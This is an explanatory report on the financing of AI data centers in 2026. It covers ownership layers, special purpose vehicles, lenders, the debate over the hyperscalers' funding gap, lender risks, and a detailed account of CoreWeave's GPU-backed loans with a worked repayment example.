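# Structured financing and GPU-backed collateral in the AI data center buildout of 2026

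## Who builds AI data centers and how they borrow

An AI data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for customers. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many simple calculations at once. In financing, "GPU" usually also includes similar AI chips and the servers built around them.

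A large site costs billions of dollars, sometimes tens of billions. The biggest technology companies used to pay for theirs mostly with their own cash, but in June 2026 the capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. So they borrow, as do smaller companies that never had that much cash. Some of the smaller companies pledge their GPUs as collateral, treating the chips like aircraft or industrial equipment, in a comparison from Columbia Business School. The risk of such a loan depends largely on which part of the data center the borrower owns and who has promised to pay for using it.

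### Land, building and chips

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough to power around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

The bottom layer is land with a power connection. The site accounts for 7% of the cost of a new data center before any chips, and power infrastructure for 21%, more than any other item, according to a 2026 cost guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, summarized in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* (2026) puts the average wait for a grid connection in the main markets at more than four years. This wait makes sites that already have power very valuable, and has allowed cryptocurrency miners with such sites, including TeraWulf and Cipher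 Mining, to become data center developers.

Lenders call the building on the land, with its electrical equipment and cooling, the shell. It houses the GPUs, servers and network gear. Sources use the word "core" differently. *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, uses "core" for the servers and chips, while JLL, a property company, uses "shell and core" for a building without them.

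*Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, estimates that a data center shell costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, or $21 million to $31 million with GPUs and servers included. A 100 MW site would therefore cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion without that equipment and $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion with it. JLL forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, excluding the tenant's equipment, up from $7.7 million in 2020. Equipment for an AI site could add up to $25 million per megawatt. Cushman & Wakefield gives a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt for the United States and Canada, also excluding chips.

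Other estimates for a complete site are higher, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's typical figure is $44 million per megawatt, including $30 million for computing hardware, but it divides the cost only by the power that reaches the servers. Dividing by the power of the whole facility, including cooling, lowers the figure to about $30 million, which is within Cleary Gottlieb's range. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimates about $35 million per megawatt, compared with Nvidia's estimate of $50 million to $60 million. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was anticipating more expensive generations of chips.

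Equipment costs more than the building in all three of these estimates, but the size of the gap varies. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a rule of thumb of one quarter for the physical structure and three quarters for the equipment. A&O Shearman values the equipment at almost four times the shell. Bernstein gives a more even split, with $3.4 million of the $5.9 million cost of installing one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips going to computing hardware and $2.5 million to physical infrastructure.

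GPUs, the expensive part of a data center, wear out much sooner than the buildings, which last for decades. Cleary Gottlieb gives GPUs an average life of about seven years and notes that some people believe it could be as little as three; A&O Shearman puts the typical maximum at five. Nobody has a long record on which to base these estimates. Epoch AI modeled the annual cost of a 1 GW site by spreading the price of each component over its working life and adding the cost of capital and operating costs. In this model, the site costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three.

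Buildings can lose value early too. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, finds that companies specializing in AI now build for about half the usual capital cost per megawatt. They pack more power into each rack, so 100 MW of equipment fits into fewer than 1,000 racks instead of more than 10,000, and they leave out much of the backup power. A training run that loses electricity can restart from its last saved checkpoint, but a service answering customers in real time is less able to tolerate outages. Loizeau expects that owners will have to refit some of these sites if real-time services become the main use. A lender counting on a building to last 25 years might want to check whether it could run those services without a refit.

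### Who owns each layer

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and technology companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They buy their own chips and house them in shells they build or rent. Developers own the land and the shell and lease them out, usually to tenants who bring their own equipment. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, own GPUs and rent out computing on them, often from inside a developer's building. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly customers. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana. A few companies do everything themselves, as xAI did with its Colossus 2 site.

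One project can involve several of these. TeraWulf borrowed to build a data center, and Fluidstack, a neocloud, agreed to lease it for its GPUs. Google promised to cover Fluidstack's lease payments under certain conditions, in return for the right to buy shares. A hyperscaler can also be a neocloud's customer. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, as Schmedders noted in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026).

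The risk of lending to a data center landlord depends mostly on the tenant. Cleary Gottlieb finds hyperscale projects easier to lend against because their tenants have stronger credit, sign longer leases and leave less often. A developer that owns only the shell also avoids most of the risk that the chips become obsolete, because that risk falls on the neocloud and its lenders.

### Borrowing in a company's own name or through a separate one

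The plainest way to borrow is in the company's own name. A hyperscaler sells bonds and repays them out of everything it earns, whether or not a particular data center turns out to be useful. The five largest US ones sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks.)

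The alternative is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns the data center and owes the debt. Its sponsor is the company or fund that sets it up, puts in the equity and arranges the borrowing. The best-known example is Beignet Investor, the vehicle behind Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The vehicle borrowed more than $27 billion, and Meta pays rent to use the campus. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* explains that Meta reports its stake and lease obligations but does not record the vehicle's debt as its own. The BIS calls arrangements like this "shadow borrowing" because it considers the obligations economically much like debt.

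Recourse determines whether the sponsor has to pay when the SPV can't. Suppose an SPV owes $900 million and defaults, and its data center sells for $700 million. Lenders with full recourse can pursue the sponsor for the missing $200 million, while lenders with no recourse lose it. Many deals fall in between, with limited recourse, which ArentFox Schiff describes as normal for construction loans. Meta, for example, has promised Beignet's investors a capped payment if it gives up the lease and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount.

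Recourse is separate from security. A secured lender can seize particular assets if the borrower defaults, and unsecured lenders can be repaid from those assets only after the secured lender has been. Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are unsecured, while specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion secured by GPUs and other assets, according to an analysis from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

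### What the debt costs and what repays it

Most loans carry a floating interest rate, made up of SOFR plus a spread. SOFR is the benchmark rate for overnight borrowing against US government bonds, and it stood at 4.02% on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026). The spread is the extra interest a particular borrower pays, quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Aldasoro and colleagues found an average spread of 620 basis points on loans from private credit funds to AI companies, which in their data include cloud and big-data firms. With SOFR at 4.02%, a loan at that spread costs 10.22% a year, or about $102 million for each billion dollars borrowed.

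Long-term bonds usually have a fixed rate, which investors set by adding a spread to the yield on US government bonds of similar length. Beignet's spread was about 225 basis points. The comparison with 620 basis points is rough because the benchmarks differ, but the gap is still very large.

Much of that gap reflects credit quality. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Debt rated at least Baa3 by Moody's or BBB- by S&P is investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no high-yield debt. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, five steps above the lowest investment grade, while TeraWulf's bonds were high-yield.

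Lenders also check a borrower's debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due in it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts Beignet's ratio at 1.12, a figure Schmedders calls "wafer-thin". If the available cash fell by 11%, it would not quite cover the payments.

The principal due depends on amortization, the repayment of a loan in instalments over its life. Beignet's bonds amortize fully by 2049, which is reasonable for a campus. A loan against chips that may last five years has to amortize much faster, or the outstanding balance will exceed what the lender could sell the chips for.

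For a building, the cash comes from a lease. Hyperscalers often sign "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. For computing, the cash comes from a multi-year customer contract. Lenders want this contract to be take-or-pay, so a customer that reserves 10,000 GPUs and uses 4,000 still pays for 10,000. The BIS describes hyperscalers making similar long-term commitments to buy or reserve power and computing capacity. Take-or-pay protects the lender if the customer needs less capacity than it expected, but not if the customer runs out of money.

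### The lenders and what they want

Banks do much of the early lending. *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* (Coulton, Messina and colleagues, 2026) calls bank project finance, in which a single project's income repays the loan, the "go-to" source for new data centers. Banks will finance construction, but they generally don't want to hold the debt for the decades a building lasts, so they expect someone else to refinance it.

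Private credit funds raise money from institutions and lend it directly, usually keeping each loan until it matures. They move quickly, negotiate terms to fit the project, and accept risks that banks and bond buyers turn down. But Coulton and colleagues find that they also lend for shorter periods, advance less against the assets and charge more. Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit loans to AI companies at more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier, with an average loan of $169 million and an average maturity of 4.7 years. The average spread was 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other private credit borrowers, so lenders either think AI companies are no riskier than ordinary mid-sized businesses or are charging them too little.

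Insurers have payments to make decades from now, so they prefer to buy long fixed-rate notes on data centers that are already open and collecting rent. Even these notes carry some risk. A&O Shearman finds that some run for 20 years or more but are backed by hyperscale contracts that typically last ten, so they depend on someone renewing.

Bond investors, such as mutual funds, pension funds and specialist managers, want debt they can sell, and most want it to be rated. The bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into the Hyperion financing and $10 billion into a data center for Oracle. Other bond investors buy securitizations, which are bonds repaid from the income of a defined set of assets held by a separate issuer.

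These lenders' interests can conflict. A property lender judges the land and building, an infrastructure lender judges the tenant and the lease, and an equipment lender worries about obsolescence. After a default, each may want control of the same site. Early funding is also difficult because tenants want proof that a site will have power and permits before they sign, while infrastructure lenders want a signed tenant before they lend. Until a tenant signs, developers fund the project with their own equity or, increasingly, with private credit.

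### The main types of deal

| Deal | Who borrows | What the borrower pledges | What repays the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | Hyperscaler | Usually nothing | All of the company's income |
| Construction loan | SPV that owns one project | Land, building and lease | Refinancing once the site opens, or rent |
| Holding-company loan | Parent of several project SPVs | Its shares in those SPVs | Cash left after the projects pay their own lenders |
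| Joint-venture SPV debt, such as Beignet | SPV owned by investors and a hyperscaler | Campus and lease | The hyperscaler's rent |
| High-yield developer bond, such as TeraWulf's | Developer | Data center and lease | The tenant's rent, or a backstop from a stronger company |
| GPU-backed loan | Neocloud, usually through an SPV | GPUs and customer contracts | Customers' payments for computing |
| Securitization | Separate issuer holding finished data centers or mortgages on them | Those buildings or mortgages, and the leases | Rent from tenants |

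## The September 2026 legal analysis and the funding gap

Hyperscalers, neoclouds and specialized compute providers turned to debt, structured deals and GPU-backed loans because they could no longer fund the buildout themselves, according to a September 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. The analysis also covers the risks for lenders and sponsors to watch.

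Lenders have reason to care whether this explanation is right, because a company that needs the money has to accept the market's terms or stop building. A company that borrows by choice can stop borrowing when loans get expensive, and can repay from its other income if a data center earns less than expected.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff puts it more mildly, describing hyperscalers as "increasingly supplementing historically self-funded expansion with debt financing". In a September 9 memo, Cleary Gottlieb says another motive for borrowing off the balance sheet is to protect the financial ratios behind a hyperscaler's credit rating. A company might borrow for that reason even if it had enough cash.

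Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) is closer to the Mondaq view. It compares roughly $60 billion of AI revenue in 2025 with roughly $400 billion of capital spending, and describes bonds, private credit and SPVs as ways to bridge the gap. (The memo, which also warns of lawsuits, was circulating again in October, as Hoffman reported in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* (2026).) The comparison shows that AI wasn't yet paying for its own buildout, but not that the companies had run out of cash, because Amazon can also pay for data centers with money from retail, and Alphabet and Meta with money from advertising. AI revenue has also grown quickly since then, with OpenAI's alone running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*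 (2026).

### Spending against cash flow

Free cash flow is a better test. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. Subtracting capital spending gives free cash flow, which the company can save, pay out to shareholders or use to repay debt. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

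The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 was $381 billion according to the Compute Law Blog, or about $410 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans add up to as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than the higher estimate for 2025.

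Operating cash flow hasn't kept up. Amazon's free cash flow for 2026 could be as low as minus $28 billion, and Alphabet's and Meta's could drop by around 90%, according to forecasts that the Compute Law Blog credits to CNBC. By late October, the building boom had pushed Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This roughly matches Epoch AI's June projection.

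So the Mondaq claim now fits Alphabet and Meta, and perhaps Amazon, in the sense that their businesses don't bring in enough cash to build at the current pace. It explains less about 2025, when the borrowing took off. Free cash flow can only drop by 90% if it starts out positive, so the CNBC forecasts imply that Alphabet and Meta had cash left over that year. Yet hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year before that, according to the Compute Law Blog. Meta closed the Hyperion deal that October, though it could probably have paid for at least the early stages of the campus with its own cash.

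Cleary Gottlieb's point about credit ratings explains some of this. A related reason, according to a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, is that borrowing through an SPV leaves the sponsor free to borrow more in its own name later. Hyperscalers may also have been saving cash for the larger bills they knew were coming.

Alphabet could still live within its cash flow in late 2026 by building fewer data centers, so "could no longer" is too strong if it means that the hyperscalers have no alternative. But each contract Alphabet signs makes cutting back harder, because a company can drop a plan for a data center much more easily than a signed lease on one. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases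 of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

Neoclouds could never fund themselves, so "no longer" is wrong for them. CoreWeave was a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto five years before its first large GPU-backed loan in August 2023, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC. In November 2021 it raised $50 million from the investment firm Magnetar in convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. At Cleary Gottlieb's 2026 prices, $50 million would pay for about 2 MW of data center, including GPUs. By mid-2023, one data center full of Nvidia's H100 chips could cost more than CoreWeave had ever raised. The company would probably have had to sell a very large part of itself to pay for one with equity.

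If lenders pulled back, a hyperscaler would have to slow down, but a neocloud might be unable to buy chips for customers it had already signed. When a hyperscaler rents computing from a neocloud, the neocloud borrows to buy the chips and the hyperscaler avoids the capital spending. Some neocloud debt therefore exists because hyperscalers wanted more computing than they were willing or able to buy.

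### The $1.5 trillion gap

The best-known estimate of how much outside money the buildout needs is Morgan Stanley's, published in July 2025. The bank forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centers worldwide through 2028, including hardware, real estate, power and construction. It expected hyperscalers to pay for about half of this from their own cash flow, leaving a gap of about $1.5 trillion.

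Morgan Stanley also estimated where the $1.5 trillion would come from. It expected private credit to supply the most, $800 billion, according to the Compute Law Blog. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* gives $200 billion for corporate debt and a combined $150 billion for asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Other sources would have to supply the remaining $350 billion.

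Morgan Stanley calculates the $1.5 trillion gap by subtracting only the hyperscalers' cash flow from the $2.9 trillion, which also includes spending by neoclouds and developers. Some of the gap is therefore money that neoclouds and developers would have had to raise anyway, so it doesn't measure how far the hyperscalers fall short of paying for their own data centers.

Morgan Stanley's total also looks too low now. The four companies' 2025 spending and 2026 plans come to about $1.1 trillion, almost 40% of what the bank expected the whole world to spend through 2028. If they kept spending at the 2026 rate for two more years, they would reach about $2.6 trillion. Some of that would go to things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, but it would still leave very little of Morgan Stanley's total for Oracle, the neoclouds, the developers and every company outside the United States.

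If total spending were 10% higher than Morgan Stanley expected and hyperscalers' cash flow were the same, the extra $290 billion would all have to come from outside financing, and the funding gap would grow by 19%. Higher cash flow would narrow the gap, but the 2026 free cash flow figures suggest that spending has been growing much faster than cash flow.

The mix of funding has also departed from the forecast. Hyperscalers sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025, already 60% of what Morgan Stanley expected from corporate debt through 2028, although some of that money may have gone to other things. Aldasoro and colleagues counted more than $200 billion of private credit loans, about a quarter of the $800 billion forecast. Securitization is small so far. According to World Finance, 27 ABS deals raised $13.3 billion for data centers in 2025, though this excludes CMBS.

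The public bond market may not be able to keep filling the funding gap. Cleary Gottlieb reports that Goldman Sachs expects limits on how much debt bond investors will take, especially from a few very large borrowers, to become "somewhat more binding in coming years". JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to need funding from every part of the capital markets, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

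Other forecasts cover different things and are hard to compare with Morgan Stanley's:

| Forecaster | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $5.3 trillion | Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2025 to 2030 |
| McKinsey | Nearly $7 trillion | Data centers worldwide, to 2030 |
| S&P | More than $900 billion | Data center investment, through 2029 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.6% of GDP a year | AI data center investment, through 2032 |

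Cleary Gottlieb reports the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey figures, ArentFox Schiff reports S&P's, and Van Nieuwerburgh's comes from a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. S&P must be counting something much narrower than the others, because ArentFox Schiff also reports that the five largest US technology companies would invest about $450 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast by $800 billion, from $4.5 trillion, after companies reported their results for the first quarter of 2026. Because the forecast can change that much in one quarter, it is at best a rough guide to how much anyone will need to borrow by 2030.

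### The risks for lenders and sponsors

All of this borrowing depends on data centers opening on time and tenants paying for them. Cleary Gottlieb's memo starts with the lease and then covers what could interrupt rent payments. The last row of the table comes from Foley & Lardner and the others from Cleary Gottlieb. The right-hand column describes the usual position, which individual contracts can change.

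| Risk | What can go wrong | Who usually bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The only tenant defaults or leaves early, and the building suits nobody else | The project's owners, then its lenders, unless a stronger company backs the rent |
| Power | The grid connection comes years late | The developer |
| Construction | The building is late or over budget | The sponsor, up to the limit of its guarantees, then the lenders |
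| Obsolescence | Better chips arrive before the loan is repaid | The owner of the chips and its lenders |
| Demand | Customers want less computing than expected | The tenant while its lease runs, then the landlord and its lenders |
| Refinancing | Debt falls due when new loans are scarce or expensive | The borrower, then its existing lenders |
| Permits and local opposition | The developer can't build on a site it has paid for | The developer and its early lenders |
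| Interest rates | Rates rise during a long construction period | Borrowers with floating-rate loans and no hedge |

In principle, an SPV protects its sponsor from most of these losses, but Foley & Lardner finds that lenders frequently require the sponsor to guarantee completion of the data center, to pay for cost overruns during construction, and to cover interest until the rent starts. Suppose a project has a budget of $1 billion and borrows 70% of it, the middle of Foley & Lardner's 60% to 80% range. The sponsor puts in the other $300 million. If costs run 20% over budget and the sponsor has guaranteed the overrun, it owes another $200 million, which raises its stake by two-thirds before any tenant has paid rent.

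One of these risks can also trigger another. If a late grid connection delays the opening, the tenant can gain the right to cancel its lease, and without a lease the backstop from a stronger company may never take effect. The lenders could then be left with an unfinished building and neither the lease nor the backstop they relied on when they made the loan. This would be especially bad for lenders who accepted a weak tenant only because of the backstop.

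Such delays are quite likely because connecting to the grid now takes longer. Cleary Gottlieb reports that US power projects finished in 2022 took five years from connection request to commercial operation, up from less than three years in 2008. It also cites an estimated US power shortfall of 45 GW through 2028. Some developers plan to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas, but they must then build a power plant and obtain an air permit. Some finance the plant separately, so that infrastructure lenders take the risk on the power and property lenders take the risk on the building.

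A state can also stop a project. On July 14, 2026, New York paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year. A developer that had already bought land there would have to keep paying for it while unable to build, and Cleary Gottlieb warns that sites could be stranded.

The scarcity of electricity does help landlords negotiate leases. According to Cleary Gottlieb, some people in the market think that developers with electricity now have more bargaining strength than hyperscalers, and leases have become more balanced, with less aggressive termination rights. A lease that is harder to cancel is better collateral. If the tenant is a neocloud, lenders still need a guarantee from its parent or a hyperscaler, or confidence that they could lease the building to someone else.

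Owning only the building still carries some risk of obsolescence. New chips may need more power and different cooling, and a tenant may prefer a newer building when its lease ends. *Keep the infra in AI infra* (2026), by BCLP, another law firm, suggests that lenders ask what will still be valuable after the first generation of hardware is replaced, and whether they could keep the site running if the customer, sponsor or operator failed. The second question may be harder, since taking over a building full of GPUs doesn't give lenders the staff to run it.

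Spreading a loan over several data centers reduces the damage one bad tenant can do. It can also introduce cross-defaults, where a default on one loan puts others into default. A&O Shearman finds that these make portfolio deals more difficult. A developer that pledges several projects together to get a lower rate could therefore lose control of good projects because of a bad one.

Demand is the hardest risk to judge because it affects everyone at once. A landlord that loses one tenant in a growing market can probably find another, but if many customers cut back together, buildings would be empty and chips unused everywhere. Morgan Stanley thinks fears that more efficient AI will reduce the need for computing are "overblown". In the forecasts that Cleary Gottlieb cites, the bank expected generative AI to offer $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2028, with profit margins near 70%. Revenue would have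 to grow about 18-fold in three years to reach that from the $60 billion that Quinn Emanuel gives for 2025.

Cleary Gottlieb considers that 2025 largely bore out the bank's expectation of a positive return, but adds that the evidence was mostly about productivity rather than traceable revenue. That gives a lender limited reassurance. More productive customers may well buy more computing, but repayment depends on how much they pay for it.

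## How a GPU-backed loan works

A neocloud uses a GPU-backed loan to buy chips that a customer has already agreed to rent. The neocloud sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), moves the customer contract into it, and has it borrow most of the cost of the chips. The customer's payments then repay the loan over about five years. The resale value of the GPUs matters to the lenders only if those payments fall short.

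CoreWeave, the largest borrower against GPUs, mostly uses delayed draw term loans (DDTLs). Lenders commit the money in advance and pay it out in stages as the SPV buys and installs equipment. CoreWeave numbers these loans, from DDTL 1.0 in 2023 to DDTL 5.5 in August 2026.

### CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan of 2023

CoreWeave closed the first large GPU-backed loan on August 3, 2023. Magnetar and Blackstone led it, and funds from Coatue, DigitalBridge, BlackRock, Pimco and Carlyle joined. The lenders reportedly advanced about 70 cents for every dollar of hardware. Wing VC estimates from this ratio that the collateral was more than $3 billion of H100 servers containing 70,000 to 100,000 GPUs.

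Upper90 had already been lending against the equipment of Crusoe, another computing company, since 2019, and cryptocurrency miners had borrowed against their machines. But nobody had borrowed billions against AI chips, or put the chips and the contracts for renting them into one SPV. Law Insider (2025), a database of contracts, lists the credit agreement under July 30, 2023, with CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II, LLC as the SPV.

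CoreWeave also gave the lenders a parent guarantee with the same date, according to its later IPO filings, so they weren't relying on the SPV alone.

Wing VC argues that the loan was possible because an investment-grade customer had signed a take-or-pay contract, with payments large enough to repay the lenders before the chips became obsolete. As a fallback, the lenders could hope to recover money by selling the chips, since H100s were then selling above list price and had long waiting lists. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes today's market similarly, with the contract as the main reason to lend and the chips as supporting collateral.

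CoreWeave then took out bigger loans. It borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to buy and maintain equipment for OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). In March 2026 it borrowed $8.5 billion through DDTL 4.0, backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contains the detailed terms of DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan from May 2026.

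### A loan in numbers

Suppose a neocloud wants to build a $1 billion GPU cluster. Its SPV borrows $800 million for five years at 6%, and the neocloud puts in the other $200 million. The customer pays $300 million a year and the cluster costs $60 million a year to run, which leaves $240 million a year to cover the loan payments.

If the SPV makes one equal payment at the end of each year, the payment is:

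800 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $190 million

The debt service coverage ratio is therefore 240 ÷ 190, or about 1.26. In millions of dollars, the loan runs like this:

| Year | Owed at start | Interest | Principal | Owed at end | Left for the neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 48 | 142 | 658 | 50 |
| 2 | 658 | 39 | 150 | 508 | 50 |
| 3 | 508 | 30 | 159 | 348 | 50 |
| 4 | 348 | 21 | 169 | 179 | 50 |
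| 5 | 179 | 11 | 179 | 0 | 50 |

Revenue could fall by about 17% before the SPV ran short. The neocloud gets back $250 million over five years on an investment of $200 million, or about 8% a year. That is only two percentage points more than the lenders earn, and they take much less risk. To do better, the neocloud needs the chips to keep earning money after the loan is repaid, which the lenders don't need.

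### The customer contract

The neocloud needs a customer first, but *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a circular problem in finding one. Lenders want a signed customer, while the customer wants to see that the neocloud can pay deposits on the equipment. Investors who might supply that money want to see a customer and lenders, and a data center operator wants both before it rents out space. Private equity firms and other investors often bring the parties together.

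The contract is usually take-or-pay and lasts five years. Nishball and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that lenders insist on a contract with, or a backstop from, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating. That was slightly too strong even then, because neither of the two customers behind DDTL 5.0 had such a rating, according to Wing VC.

Take-or-pay also protects lenders less than its name suggests, because the neocloud still has to keep the GPUs working. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) warns that a customer may have the right not to pay if service levels drop, and that service credits (discounts for poor service) can "quietly erode" a contract that looks solid. In the invented example, credits worth 5% of revenue would cost the neocloud $15 million a year, almost a third of its $50 million, though the lenders would still get their money.

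Because of this, lenders read the contract clause by clause, and Clifford Chance reports that banks are having contracts amended while the parties are still negotiating. The firm also describes live monitoring of performance after signing, with triggers that let lenders stop funding or demand early repayment if the service gets worse.

Many customers pay part of the price up front. CoreWeave's customers pay 15% to 25% of the contract's value at signing, according to Wing VC. The firm compares these deposits to equity because they absorb losses before the lenders do. The example contract is worth $1.5 billion over five years, so even a 15% deposit would be $225 million, more than the neocloud's whole stake.

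If the customer gets its deposit back through equal deductions from its later payments, the neocloud's revenue falls by $45 million a year. The effect on the lenders then depends on whether the deposit replaces equity or debt. If the neocloud uses the deposit in place of its own $200 million and still borrows $800 million, coverage drops to 1.03, which leaves almost no margin. If it keeps its own money in and borrows $225 million less, coverage rises to 1.43.

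### What goes into the SPV

The borrower under DDTL 5.0 is an SPV called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, which CoreWeave owns through a chain of other companies. CoreWeave signed one of the two customer contracts and then transferred it to the SPV. The SPV is a direct party to the other. The SPV also needs space for the chips, so the agreement covers leases and similar contracts at four data center sites.

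The SPV can buy equipment from the manufacturer or from CoreWeave. If CoreWeave has already started using the equipment, it can sell that equipment to the SPV within six months, at cost minus depreciation. CoreWeave can therefore order chips before the loan is ready and use the loan to recover what it spent.

The SPV pledges nearly all its assets, including the chips, customer contracts and bank accounts. Its immediate parent pledges the shares in the SPV. After a default, lenders could therefore try to take over the SPV itself, with its contracts in place, rather than just seize the servers.

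The SPV must also operate separately from CoreWeave. It must keep its own accounts and records, send its own invoices, and never mix its money with CoreWeave's. At least one of its managers must be independent, and the lenders must approve that person. These requirements are meant to stop CoreWeave's other creditors from reaching the SPV's assets if CoreWeave goes bankrupt.

The SPV's separation from CoreWeave is mostly legal. CoreWeave provides services to the SPV under a management agreement, so if CoreWeave collapsed, the lenders would need someone else to run the cluster.

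### How lenders pay out the money

To draw part of the loan, the SPV sends a request at least five business days ahead. It includes purchase orders for the GPUs and a calculation of the revenue they should bring in under the customer contracts. Before lenders pay for equipment under DDTL 5.0, the following must generally be true:

- The SPV or one of its subsidiaries owns the equipment, or is about to.
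- The equipment is at the data center or close by.
- The data halls have power, and the site has contracts for enough of it to last as long as the customer contract.
- The insurance is in force.
- The SPV is not in default, and its reserve account is full.

The conditions on delivery and power don't apply to a small amount of secondary equipment, such as networking gear, worth up to 5% of the total.

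Total borrowing can't exceed 71.42% of the cost of buying and installing the equipment, plus the fees for arranging the loan. A $1 billion cluster would therefore support a loan of about $714 million before fees, not the $800 million in the example. At the same interest rate, the smaller loan would have coverage of about 1.42. Nishball and colleagues give a normal range of 70% to 80%, so the example's 80% is at the aggressive end.

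Lenders can pay for GPUs that have power and a building but haven't yet passed the customer's acceptance tests. For some later draws, the SPV needs written confirmation of acceptance only if it hasn't reached a milestone by an agreed date, and an email is enough.

Drawing the loan in stages saves the SPV interest, because it pays only 0.5% a year on money it hasn't drawn. In the example, drawing the full $800 million six months early would cost $24 million in interest, while leaving it undrawn for those six months would cost $2 million. Lenders also avoid funding chips before a data center is ready to run them.

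The borrower can draw the loan only until a set deadline. Any undrawn part of the commitment then lapses, and CoreWeave would have to pay for the remaining equipment some other way. The SPV had until September 30, 2026 to draw DDTL 5.0, only four and a half months after signing. The deadline for DDTL 4.0 is much later, in June 2027 (CoreWeave, 2026).

### Where the customer's money goes

The customer pays into an account that the SPV has pledged to the lenders. The SPV normally moves the money itself, but an agreement with the bank allows the lenders' agent to take control if there is trouble. The SPV must use the money in a fixed order, which financiers call a waterfall. In DDTL 5.0 it is:

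| Order | Payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Operating costs due within 60 days, such as data center rent, power and insurance |
| 2 | Fees and expenses of the lenders' agents and the account bank |
| 3 | Interest, and regular payments on interest rate hedges |
| 4 | Scheduled principal, and any costs of ending a hedge |
| 5 | The reserve account, until it is full |
| 6 | A blocked account, if a customer contract is at risk |
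| 7 | Other costs, including CoreWeave's management fee |
| 8 | CoreWeave, if the SPV meets certain conditions |

Lenders let the electricity company be paid before them because if the SPV stopped paying for power, the GPUs would stop working and the customer could stop paying. CoreWeave can also recover what it spends on the SPV's operating costs before the lenders are paid, but it receives its own fee only after they have received their interest and principal.

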